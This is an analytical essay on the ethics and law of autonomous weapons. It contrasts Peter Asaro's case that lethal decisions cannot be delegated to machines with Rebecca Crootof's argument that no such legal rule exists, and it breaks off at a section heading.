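# Delegating lethal decisions to autonomous weapons: the arguments of Peter Asaro and Rebecca Crootof

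## What it means to hand a lethal decision to a machine

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human action, meaning that it chooses the particular object or person to attack and then attacks. Navies have carried guns of this kind for years as a last defence against missiles, with little objection. The prospect of machines selecting and attacking people made the subject controversial. Governments have discussed it since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, but have not agreed on binding rules.

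Much of the scholarly dispute is about what counts as "delegation". To delegate a decision is to give someone or something else the authority to make it. A soldier who aims and fires a rifle delegates nothing, because the soldier has already chosen whom to shoot. A person who launches a weapon without knowing what it will hit seems to have done something different, though some writers deny this.

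Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, researched neural networks and robot vision before turning to autonomous weapons. In 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Asaro argued that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to start using lethal force to an automated process, and that states should ban autonomous weapons by treaty.

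Rebecca Crootof is a law professor at the University of Richmond. In 2024 she became the first visiting scholar in the programme on ethical, legal and societal implications at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to the University of Richmond School of Law's profile *Rebecca Crootof*. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), she answered that international law contains no rule of the kind Asaro describes and that armed forces already use some autonomous weapons lawfully. She wants states to regulate these weapons, and in later work argues that states should be liable for the unlawful harm the weapons cause.

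### One attack in six steps

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This sequence is usually called the "kill chain", and we can use it to say fairly exactly what a given weapon automates. Suppose the target is a truck carrying an air-defence radar.

In the find step, a sensor picks up a possible target, in this case a radar signal from a wood. To fix the target, analysts point more sensors at the spot until they are confident that the signal comes from an enemy radar and know its position precisely enough to hit it. They then track it by watching it continuously. If the truck drives off and they lose it, they have to go back a step or two.

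In the fourth step, "target", staff decide what effect they want and which weapon would achieve it. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby and check the plan against the law of war, the rules of engagement (a military's own orders about when its forces may fire) and a list of places that nobody may strike. Then they get approval. This step can take longer than any other. In the next step, "engage", someone confirms that the truck is hostile and sends the order to the operator, who fires. In the last step, staff examine the sensor recordings and work out whether to attack again.

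A remotely piloted drone such as the American Predator or Reaper automates much of this but is not autonomous, because people still make every targeting and firing decision, as Asaro points out. Its software can take off, land, fly between waypoints, hold an orbit over the wood and process images, all of which helps with finding, fixing and tracking. The aircraft that spots the truck may also carry the missile, so a crew can sometimes go from first detection to attack more quickly, without a long approval process.

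The Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy mounts on ships, instead fires at targets that come towards it. Crootof describes how it collects data in real time, identifies possible threats and checks whether each one is approaching the ship, could manoeuvre to hit it and is moving at a speed within a certain range. If a threat meets all three criteria, the gun fires unless someone overrides it. It therefore automates every step from find to engage. At the fourth step, criteria that people wrote in advance, together with the decision to switch the gun on, replace an officer's judgement about the individual missile.

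The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that can circle over an area until it detects something to attack. Over the wood, it would search for radar signals, compare them with parameters people had programmed, and destroy the source. Whoever launched it would know what kind of target it would hit but not which one. If a second radar truck a few kilometres away switched on first, the Harpy might well destroy that one instead. The Harpy too automates every step through the attack and leaves only the assessment to others.

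Asaro counts a weapon as autonomous if it carries out the target step or the engage step independently of direct human control. The Phalanx and the Harpy meet this definition, but the Predator does not. Crootof uses a narrower definition that excludes ordinary landmines, for instance, but she classifies these three weapons the same way.

A weapon can be autonomous without being sophisticated. A Reaper can do many more things than a Harpy, which responds only to radars, but only the Harpy is autonomous. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews noted in November 2026. But such a weapon does need a target profile, a set of sensor characteristics that it treats as marking a target. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) gives heat, movement, shape and speed as examples. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian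 organisation that promotes the laws of war, warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) that users will therefore probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

The autonomous weapons in use in 2026 include defensive guns like the Phalanx (*Warfare*, 2026) and a few attack drones. One of these drones, the Russian V2U, selects and engages targets after launch, as McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*.

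A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how little separates a drone that chooses its own target from others used in the war. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russian operators sent the drone towards a petrol station with no radio link back to them. Its software chose what to hit, most likely some propane tanks, but the drone missed and struck an apartment building, killing three people. Both armies also fly drones on which an operator picks the target and software steers only the last seconds of the attack, so that jamming the radio link no longer helps the defender. The two types can share an airframe, a camera and a computer (in this case an Nvidia module that sells from $249), and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final choice.

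### In, on and off the loop

People who write about autonomous weapons often describe a person's role in an attack by its place in "the loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in the use of force. Asaro traces the phrase to human factors engineering, where a human in the loop is an integral part of the system.

With a human in the loop, software may find the radar truck and mark it on a screen, but an operator must approve the strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks out the truck and attacks it unless a supervisor who is watching stops the attack in time. With the human off the loop, the weapon searches for radars with no human involvement after launch.

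Whether a human is in the loop or off it depends at least as much on how people use a weapon as on how engineers built it. Aegis, a US Navy combat system that can control the Phalanx, has four modes. In the mode the navy labels "semiautomatic", a human operator controls decisions about lethal force and is therefore in the loop. In "casualty" mode, meant for a ship whose operators are incapacitated, the system fires defensively by itself, with the human off the loop.

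The borders between these categories are also unclear. *Warfare* classes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a given area as off the loop, although a commander who can switch it off might seem to be on the loop. It does so because the gun both selects and engages targets, and because no human can monitor and react at anything like its speed. It classes Israel's Iron Dome, a defence against rockets, in the same way. Crootof is undecided about how to classify Iron Dome. She reports that it needs an operator's permission to launch, which suggests a human in the loop, but that the operator has only seconds to give it. As Outlook India rightly warns, these are not agreed legal categories.

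US doctrine foresees a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised that April. The principles call current practice "human in the loop" and foresee systems in which AI initiates an action while people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

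Asaro thinks having a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient, because a badly trained person who has to approve targets at speed "may be no better than an automaton". People also disagree about how much involvement would amount to "meaningful human control".

### The rules an attacker has to follow

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a conflict may fight. Three of its rules come up often in arguments about autonomous weapons.

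Distinction requires attackers to tell lawful targets from protected people and things. Attackers may target combatants, military objectives and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. They may not target other civilians, civilian property, or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. The radar truck is a lawful target, but the tractor parked next to it is not.

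Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Destroying the truck in an empty wood raises no proportionality problem, but the same strike may well be unlawful if the crew has parked it in the courtyard of a full apartment block. Courts judge the commander by what a reasonable person could have expected from the information available at the time, so an attack that harms more civilians than expected is not automatically a violation.

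The duty to take feasible precautions applies even to attacks that pass both tests. If an attacker can wait for the truck to leave the courtyard, or destroy it with a smaller warhead, without any real military disadvantage, the attacker has to do so. This duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Under Article 36 of the same treaty, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Asaro reads this to cover old weapons used in new ways. On his reading, an air force that adds target-selecting software to a drone it has already approved must review the drone again. He doubts that reviewers could do this well, since nobody can foresee how a complex system will act in every situation.

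Human rights law applies in peacetime too, when police forces, border guards and prisons could use the same technology. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing. A police officer may shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage, but not a shoplifter who runs away. The right to due process entitles people to contest what the state proposes to do to them, as a defendant does by challenging the evidence in court. Asaro describes it as a right to question the rules and whether they fit the case, and to have a human listen.

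### Whether it can, whether it may, whether it should

One might ask three questions about a gun on wheels that guards a road and fires at enemy fighters. People who argue about autonomous weapons often switch between these questions.

One question is whether the machine can do the job well. A man with a rifle beside the road is a lawful target if he is a soldier or a civilian who has joined the fighting, but not if he is a civilian policeman. In 2015 Crootof wrote that most people agreed autonomous weapons could not tell combatants from civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought robots might manage it in as little as ten years, while Sharkey doubted that they ever would. This is an empirical question, and the answer can change with every new generation of sensors and software.

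Whether using the gun is lawful depends on the rules, and on where and when someone uses it. A weapon that cannot discriminate at all can be lawful in the right place. Crootof cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt's example of the Scud missiles Iraq fired at troops in a desert with no civilians during the Gulf War of 1990–1991. Conversely, a laser that unfailingly blinded only enemy soldiers would still be illegal, because a treaty bans blinding lasers.

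Asaro insists on separating the question of whether it is right to let a machine decide to kill from the empirical question of how well it would perform. His clearest statement of the point concerns courts, where he writes that no level of performance should persuade anyone to accept an automated system in place of human judgement. He takes a similar view of killing. Statistics showing that an autonomous gun makes fewer mistakes than a human sentry would not change his mind, although they might persuade someone whose only concern was civilian deaths.

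Asaro and Crootof disagree mainly about the law. Asaro thinks existing law already implies his moral principle. Crootof thinks the principle is a moral claim, or at best a proposal for a new legal rule. Even if she is right, letting a weapon fire by itself could still be morally wrong.

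## Asaro's argument that the decision to kill cannot be delegated, 2008–2012

Asaro developed his principle largely in response to Ronald Arkin, an engineer who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Georgia Tech. Arkin thought armed robots could comply with the law of war better than soldiers do, and he set out to design software that would make them do so. He proposed the project in 2006 to the U.S. Army Research Office, which funded it, according to Communications of the ACM.

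### The ethical governor

Arkin's argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts from how soldiers behave. He cites a 2006 report from the Surgeon General's Office on American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% of all respondents thought troops should treat every noncombatant as an insurgent. Asked about a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report it. These are attitudes and self-reports, so they don't measure how many crimes the troops committed. But they suggest that a robot could improve on human soldiers without being perfect, which is all Arkin claims.

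Arkin gives several reasons why robots might perform better than human soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes.

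The central part of the design is the "ethical governor", software that checks every lethal action the robot's other systems generate before the command reaches the weapons. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The robot first uses its sensors to classify a possible target as a combatant or a noncombatant, with a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot does not attack. Otherwise, the governor checks the attack against prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and blocks it if it violates any of them. Even if the attack violates none, the robot holds fire unless the rules of engagement specifically require an attack.

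The last check is for proportionality. Starting with the most effective weapon, the software searches for a release point that would destroy the target with the least damage to everything else. It compares the expected damage with a table that grades each target's military importance from 1 to 5, where a higher grade permits more civilian harm. If the damage is too high, the software tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack and informs the operator.

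Arkin's group tested a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the zone where it is authorized to attack. The governor blocks the strike because a rule against attacks near cultural sites covers the cemetery. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor shifts the release point of a 500-pound bomb until the blast spares both buildings. Anyone in the taxi may still die, but the governor allows the strike because the table permits "low" collateral damage for a target of that grade.

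The designers made up the numbers in that table for the demonstration, and they assumed that the drone could already tell soldiers from civilians. Arkin lists telling the two apart reliably among the "daunting problems" that remained. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon meant to use the system.

### From a mixed verdict to a principle

Before calling for a ban, Asaro asked how robots fit into just war theory, which covers when it is right to go to war and how to fight justly. His 2008 paper "How just could a robot war be?" used the theory as Michael Walzer had set it out in *Just and Unjust Wars*. In one scenario, robots take over a country, and Asaro asks whether another state would have a just cause to intervene. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, he concluded that by Walzer's theory autonomous weapons are neither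 completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable.

Two years later, in the interview *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro (2010) was more definite and called for an international ban on all autonomous lethal systems. He objected that the governor treats ethics as a black box, a module that engineers can bolt on, whereas people who face a moral decision deliberate about it. A gun that will not fire at innocent people makes its owner less likely to shoot them, but not more ethical. Asaro preferred to study what information soldiers use when they decide whether to shoot, and to build equipment that helps them decide better. He rather liked the governor as a safety catch on a human-operated weapon, where it would give a warning that the operator has to override.

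The 2012 article contains the full argument. Asaro does not number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Killing a person is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. A killing is not arbitrary only if a human with the duty to decide has made an informed and considered decision that force is legitimate in that case.
3. This decision takes judgement, because the rules of war and of justice do not apply themselves.
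4. Someone who holds authority to use lethal force may pass it only to another responsible human, and must then supervise that human.
5. An automated process is not a responsible human and cannot make a human decision, however well it performs.
6. So nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to start using lethal force to an automated process.

Asaro's conclusion that the decision to kill cannot be delegated to a machine follows if a legitimate killing needs a human decision, or if authority can pass only to responsible humans. In either case, the argument does not strictly need the claim about judgement. That claim explains why the law would require a human decision, and it is the part of the argument that progress in computing could most easily undermine.

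### Judgement in the law of war

Asaro thinks the common engineering view of distinction, as a task of sorting people into civilians and combatants by some rule, however complicated, misdescribes the law. His example is the civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting. In 2009 the Red Cross published guidance with a three-part test for such participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or things ("threshold of harm"). It must cause that harm in one causal step, or be an integral part of an operation that does ("direct causation"). And it must be designed to help one side in the conflict at the other's expense ("belligerent nexus").

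Suppose a drone sees a man digging beside a road at night. He meets all three conditions if he is burying a bomb for the insurgents, and none if he is clearing a drain. He might also be burying a bomb to kill a neighbour in a quarrel about land. That act would be deadly and direct, but the guidance excludes violence between civilians, so he would be a murderer and not a lawful military target. The picture from the drone could be the same in all three cases, and telling them apart requires knowing about the village, the road and the man's intentions. Asaro points out that the Red Cross calls these conditions guidance rather than rules, because they help a person work through several layers of interpretation.

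Proportionality depends on judgement even more obviously, since someone has to weigh lives against a military objective and neither has a fixed value. In Arkin's table, a taxi passenger's death is acceptable for a grade 2 convoy because somebody wrote "permissible" in that cell. One could reply on Arkin's behalf that this is also human judgement, exercised earlier, but the person who filled in the table knew nothing about this particular taxi.

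*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics exaggerate how much interpretation distinction requires. In a war between regular armies, a weapon often only has to tell whether an object is a tank or a fighter jet, and soldiers wear uniforms, which machines can already recognise. Surrender can also be recognised from outward signs, because the law protects a combatant who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, for instance by laying down arms and raising both hands. Some existing autonomous platforms can recognise these gestures. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes bulldozers for tanks can still be lawful to use on an empty plain, as with the Scuds in the desert.

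This is convincing for tanks and uniformed soldiers in open country, and it narrows Asaro's claim a good deal. It is less convincing for the man beside the road. The three-part test matters mainly in wars where fighters look like everyone else, and the same article treats those wars as the harder case. In *Robots and Respect*, Asaro's co-founder Rob Sparrow similarly thinks that using these weapons against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he concedes that the usual criticisms do not show that the weapons are inherently incapable of discrimination. He still supports a prohibition on other grounds, though he admits that its theoretical foundations are weaker than critics have sometimes maintained.

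Some of what Asaro wrote about computers in 2012 is now out of date. He expected autonomous systems to have "only highly limited capabilities for learning" at best. He contrasted law with chess, which computers had mastered because its rules need no interpretation. He wrote that no known system could consider incompatible perspectives on a legal case and draw insight from them, and that it might well be impossible to build one. Language models now do this routinely, generating rival readings of a text, arguments for each and an assessment of which is stronger. Engineers also train recognition software on examples instead of writing every rule in advance.

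Asaro also noted in 2012 that nobody had a metric for a machine's compliance with the law of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) proposes two for language models that choose targets in simulated conflicts. The first is how often a model picks purely civilian targets, and any rate above zero indicates a violation of distinction. The second is how often it picks infrastructure with both civilian and military uses. A high rate on the second does not show that the model broke the law, but someone must carefully assess its choices for proportionality and precautions.

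### Justice and command

Asaro's main claim about justice is that human judgement is "constitutive" of it, meaning that it is part of what makes a procedure just. This claim does not depend on what computers cannot do, so advances in computing have not undermined it. An opinion poll that predicted every result without error would still not be an election, because an election requires people to vote. Similarly, Asaro thinks that a program that always reached the same verdict as a good court would not have given anyone a trial, because no human would have heard the defendant's objections.

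Duncan MacIntosh draws the opposite conclusion from the same ideals. He argues that much of legal and moral life consists in trying to discipline ourselves to follow rules, which a machine could also follow, so the highest ideals of law would require us to transfer adjudication and enforcement to robots. Each seems to pick out one of the things people want from courts. MacIntosh wants judges to apply the same rule to everyone, which people do badly, while Asaro wants somebody to listen when the rule does not fit the case. Asaro also says that most attempts to automate administrative justice had made it much worse, but this is an empirical point, and a better program would answer it.

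A greater difficulty is that an enemy soldier gets no hearing or appeal before someone shoots him, and the law of war does not say he should. The argument from due process therefore fits an armed police robot much better than a weapon on a front line. To extend it to war, Asaro says that the rule of distinction requires someone to consider the lives an attack may take, as well as to tell combatants from civilians. That is a moral reading of the rule, and it is hard to show that the states that adopted the rule shared it.

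Asaro also argues from the structure of military command. When a colonel orders a captain to take a hill, the captain gains authority to decide whom to shoot, and the colonel has to supervise how the captain uses it. If the captain shoots prisoners, a court can try the captain and perhaps the colonel. Asaro says that every layer of a military, from the commander-in-chief down to the private, has a human who bears both authority and responsibility. A machine can bear neither, so it cannot take a place in this chain.

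Arkin's side can reply that the colonel never gives the authority away. Arkin's governor permits an attack only while somebody has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it, which makes the robot look more like the colonel's weapon than like a captain. That description was itself disputed. The argument from command also leaves unclear whether a "responsible human" is needed for being responsible or for being human. If someone eventually built a machine that could bear responsibility, Asaro's reasons about command would seem to allow an officer to delegate to it. Asaro would still say no, because he thinks the law needs a human as its legal agent, apart from needing a moral agent. But that is the claim about justice again, so the argument from command is less independent of it than it looks.

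### Killing without human reasons

Asaro writes that without human control, supervision and responsibility, nothing can guarantee that a use of force is not arbitrary. He must mean that a killing is arbitrary if no human considered the reasons for it. If he meant only that it did not follow a rule, the claim would be wrong, because a machine that always follows a published rule is less arbitrary in that sense than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier.

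Human killing in war may not pass this test. The law allows a sniper to shoot an enemy soldier who is eating lunch, even if the sniper knows nothing about him except which army he belongs to. If a killing is non-arbitrary only when someone has reasons that concern this particular person, much lawful killing in war is arbitrary. If a general reason such as "he is wearing the enemy's uniform" is enough, a programmer can supply it in advance.

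A killing can be arbitrary even when a human has a reason for it. For example, a marine might kill a farmer because he believes, as some marines in Arkin's survey did, that every noncombatant is an insurgent. Asaro can accept this, since he says only that human involvement is necessary, not sufficient.

Perhaps the best version of his claim is that the sniper could have held fire. The sniper was looking at this soldier, might have noticed something that the rule does not mention, and will have to answer for the shot if it was wrong. None of this is true of a programmer who wrote a rule two years earlier. This version distinguishes the sniper from the machine, but it no longer requires that anyone actually deliberated, as Asaro does in the 2012 article.

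### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Asaro distinguishes two kinds of argument for autonomous weapons. The first, like Arkin's, is that engineering can remove the effects of human failings. The second is that if a weapon puts fewer people at risk, there is a moral duty to use it. For the second, he cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser's work on remotely piloted drones, which relies on a "principle of unnecessary risk". *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains that Strawser sees drones as the latest in a long line of weapons, from spears to tanks, that move soldiers further from harm, and that he thinks the principle justifies all of them if the war is just.

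Asaro replies first that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger and removes much of the fear and stress that cause mistakes, so there is no need to automate the decision itself. Second, he argues that if a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than people can, the army could just as easily use it to advise a person, benefiting from its accuracy while leaving the decision to a human.

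The reply about remote control is the weaker of the two. Arkin had already worried about "numbed killing" by drone crews who bomb Afghanistan from Nevada, and he says that abuses are well documented even when an operator is directly in charge. Distance may reduce conscience as well as fear. Remote control also fails when the enemy jams an army's radio links.

The adviser is a better idea, and we can test it with invented numbers. Suppose that over several months 1,000 armed people approach a checkpoint. Of these, 800 are farmers who carry rifles because of thieves, and 200 are fighters who mean to attack.

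| Who decides (invented figures) | Farmers shot | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 40 | 30 |
| Soldier with the machine's advice | 20 | 20 |
| Machine alone | 10 | 10 |

The advice halves the number of farmers the soldier shoots, but the machine alone shoots even fewer. This can happen if the soldier catches four of the machine's ten mistakes but shoots 14 farmers against its advice (10 − 4 + 14 = 20). If he had wrongly overruled the machine only three times, the total would be nine, one fewer than with the machine alone. The soldier with advice therefore does better than the machine alone only when he corrects more errors than he adds. Whether he does is an empirical question, and Asaro's argument gives no reason to expect the same answer everywhere.

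Asaro could have used a stronger design. If the governor can act as a safety catch, it can also act as a lock, so that the gun fires only when the soldier decides to shoot and the machine agrees. Only the six farmers whom both misjudge would then die. Such a lock can never lead to more wrongful shootings than the same machine working alone, because the machine would have taken every one of those shots anyway. So if all that matters is how many civilians the army shoots by mistake, the machine alone is never better than the lock.

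However, the lock can lead to more deaths if the soldier spares fighters whom the machine would have shot. Suppose the soldier spares 12, in addition to the ten that the machine misses, and each of these 22 fighters goes on to kill one person. The machine alone then leads to 20 deaths (ten farmers and ten later victims), and the lock leads to 28. In this case the machine alone does best, and Asaro has to hold that the army should keep the soldier even though eight more people die.

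Asaro does hold this, writing that human review must come before lethal force even if the machine is "measurably better than human performance". He would presumably say what he says about courts, that nobody should abolish trials because an algorithm convicts fewer innocent people. But the eight people also had a right to life, and Asaro bases his argument partly on that right. The duty to take feasible precautions is also a problem for him. In a 2011 speech that he quotes, Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the Red Cross, said it could be argued that a commander must consider using remote-controlled weapons or robots where this is practicable and would harm fewer civilians. Asaro calls the idea appealing but does not explain why his principle should outrank the duty.

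A later argument by Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, gives Asaro some support. They object to autonomous weapons even if these obey the law better than people do, because the law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not generally require it. Soldiers sometimes let an enemy go, out of compassion or for no clear reason, so wars do less harm than the law would allow. A machine that attacks every lawful target it finds turns this permission into a requirement. Arkin's governor is not quite as bad, since it attacks only when the rules of engagement require it, but when they do, it cannot show mercy.

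In the invented table, the 12 fighters whom the soldier spared count as misses, but one of them might be a boy too terrified to raise his rifle. Anyone who compares humans and machines by error rates is therefore counting the soldier's restraint as a failure.

Shany and Shereshevsky's objection is less absolute than Asaro's. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force*, they accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh it, and that it would be weaker if engineers built a machine that sometimes refrained from lawful attacks. They might keep a human soldier if a machine would save eight more lives, but not if it would save 800 more. This position is easier to defend than a principle that holds however many lives are at stake, but it means that autonomous weapons could be justified if they performed well enough.

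### When there is no time to review

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, regard Iron Dome as autonomous in practice because its operators have only a split second to override a launch.

Interceptors that shoot down rockets are not a serious problem for Asaro, because his principle protects human lives and these weapons do not attack anyone. He says that states negotiating a treaty could discuss exemptions for missile defences and for reactive armour, which protects a vehicle by exploding outwards against an incoming shell. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly propose allowing full autonomy for some defensive systems that attack only objects, but not for systems that kill people.

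Asaro's argument is hard to apply when a ship must defend itself against an attacker with a person on board. If a piloted aircraft dives at the ship and the crew has three seconds to respond, no human can deliberate that fast, and a gun like the Phalanx will fire whether or not a pilot is on board.

Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield planned in the 1980s, had similarly argued that people react too slowly to a nuclear attack, so the response should be fully automatic. In his 2010 interview Asaro replied that such an attack is very improbable, whereas an automatic system can malfunction in many ways, and that the malfunctions could easily be the greater danger. He thought it better to keep humans in the loop and accept that they may fail.

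This is a good argument about nuclear war, but it depends on the odds. On a ship that is attacked every week, the gun may well save more people than it endangers. Asaro could then say either that the crew should leave the gun off and risk death, or that the captain made the necessary human decision by switching it on in waters where only attackers would come at the ship in that way. Most people would prefer the second answer, but it allows one decision to cover killings that have not happened yet.

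### How much one decision can cover

Asaro wants an informed human decision in "each and every use of force", but he does not say how to count uses. Suppose an officer orders artillery to shell a trench with forty soldiers in it. The officer has not considered any of them individually and may not know how many there are. If every death needs its own decision, artillery is illegitimate, and so is most of modern war. Asaro does not say this, so one decision can evidently cover forty deaths.

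But then the officer who launches a Harpy at a wood full of enemy radars can also claim to have made a decision that covers whatever it hits. Asaro would answer that the artillery officer chose a particular trench, while the Harpy's user chose only a type of target. He defines an autonomous weapon by the absence of a "specific, conscious, and deliberate" human decision. But a decision can be more or less specific. Artillery officers sometimes fire at a map square because the enemy is probably somewhere inside it, and the decision to launch a Harpy with ten minutes of fuel over a small wood might be more specific than that.

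To draw a line here, Asaro would need to say how much a person has to know about the target, the place and the time before the decision counts as a decision about that attack. In the 2012 article, he says only that a human must be "meaningfully involved", without specifying how much knowledge that requires. Shelling a trench may still differ from releasing a weapon that roams for a week, but the difference seems to be one of degree, and a principle about delegation needs a boundary.

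### From what the law presupposes to what it forbids

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban, called the objection to machine killing a moral principle "that one either accepts or does not". Asaro replied that the principle is already implicit in the law. The law of war, he argued, presupposes that combatants are human, because it addresses human beings, requires them to consider the consequences of their actions and appeals to their humanity.

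This is true, but it doesn't follow that the law forbids anything else. A traffic code that tells drivers to keep a proper lookout presupposes human drivers because there were no others when legislators wrote it. They never considered whether it prohibits driverless cars. Other presuppositions do prohibit the alternatives. The law of wills presupposes that people decide for themselves who inherits their property, and even a program that guessed their wishes perfectly could not make their wills for them. The two cases differ in the purpose of the rule. A driverless car that avoids collisions serves the purpose of the traffic code, but no program can serve the purpose of a will, which is to let that person choose.

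Whether a machine can comply with distinction and proportionality depends on what those rules are for. If they exist only to protect civilians, a machine that protects civilians better than human combatants do would serve their purpose. Asaro thinks they also require combatants to deliberate about the lives that may be lost. If he is right, the law of war resembles the law of wills, and no machine can comply with it. His evidence is that applying the rules takes compassion and judgement. But they might require judgement only because nobody had yet found another way to apply them.

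Other writers have tried to supply the missing step. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016), Benvenisti and Lieblich argued that a state at war exercises executive power over individuals, much as a government agency does, so basic principles of administrative law should apply. One of these is that officials must actually exercise the discretion they have. An official who may grant or refuse permits, for example, cannot let a formula refuse them all. This would be a real prohibition, but only if one accepts that administrative law applies on the battlefield. Amoroso and Tamburrini deny that states have created a new customary rule on human control, and instead infer a requirement for it from humanitarian law, criminal law and human rights law taken together.

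Asaro is inconsistent about how much the law already requires. He calls human review a legal requirement "in many important instances", not all. Near the end of the article he writes that killing without human reason, judgement and compassion is immoral and "should be illegal", which suggests that it is not yet illegal and comes close to conceding Crootof's point.

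## Crootof's reply that no such rule exists in law, 2015

Crootof was a doctoral student at Yale when she published *The Killer Robots Are Here* in the *Cardozo Law Review*. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in November 2012, and by May 2014 delegates from more than eighty states were discussing the idea in Geneva. Supporters and opponents of a ban mostly assumed that the weapons did not exist yet. Crootof thought this assumption was wrong and had distorted the legal debate, including the part about Asaro's principle.

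Crootof defines an autonomous weapon, roughly, as one that can attack a particular target without a human having to act first. She argues that armed forces already use such weapons and that hardly anyone says this is illegal. She concludes that autonomous weapons cannot be unlawful as a class, and that lawyers would do better to work out how states should regulate them. Her argument depends heavily on her definition, because someone who defines autonomy differently can accept all her facts and reply that they concern some other kind of weapon.

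### Four definitions of autonomy

Engineers rate a robot's autonomy on several scales at once, such as how often it has to contact its operator and how well it copes with uncertainty. The Air Force Research Laboratory had a scale with eleven levels. Crootof thinks a scale this fine is unsuitable for a treaty, because the treaty might treat two weapons that do the same thing in battle differently for technical reasons. She wants the definition to depend on whether a human has to act before the machine uses lethal force against a specific target.

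Crootof thinks Asaro's definition includes too much. He calls a weapon autonomous if it can start using lethal force without a "specific, conscious, and deliberate" human decision. A landmine fits this definition, since nobody decides to kill the person who steps on it. Crootof objects to putting the crudest mine in the same class as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The grouping is consistent with Asaro's philosophical argument, because in neither case does a human decide on the killing, but anyone drafting his treaty would have to ban or exempt many old weapons.

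The British Ministry of Defence adopted a much stricter definition in 2011. To count as autonomous, a system had to understand "higher level intent", grasp a situation as well as a human does and be in effect self-aware. The ministry classed any system that merely follows rules as automated, however complex the rules. No machine met this standard for autonomy in 2015, so Britain could have a policy against using autonomous weapons without giving up any it had. The Royal Air Force had advertised its Brimstone missile as "fully autonomous" in 2007, but under the ministry's definition it was only automated.

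Crootof prefers the definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", even if a supervisor can override it. She objects to the department's separate category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This category includes some homing missiles that find their target after launch, provided crews use them in ways that make it likely that only the intended targets are in view. But if a "specific target group" can be whatever tanks the missile happens to find, most autonomous weapons could qualify as semi-autonomous. Mark Gubrud, a member of the committee Asaro co-founded, called this a loophole.

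Crootof defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "is capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" and does so "based on conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". The table applies the wording of all four definitions to two weapons.

| Definition | What a weapon must be able to do | Ordinary landmine | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asaro, 2012 | Start using lethal force without a specific human decision | Autonomous | Autonomous |
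| US Defense Department, 2012 | Select and engage targets without further human intervention | Autonomous, on a literal reading | Autonomous |
| British Defence Ministry, 2011 | Understand intentions and situations as a human does | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Crootof, 2015 | Draw conclusions from data, then select and engage targets | Not autonomous | Autonomous |

### The clauses of Crootof's definition

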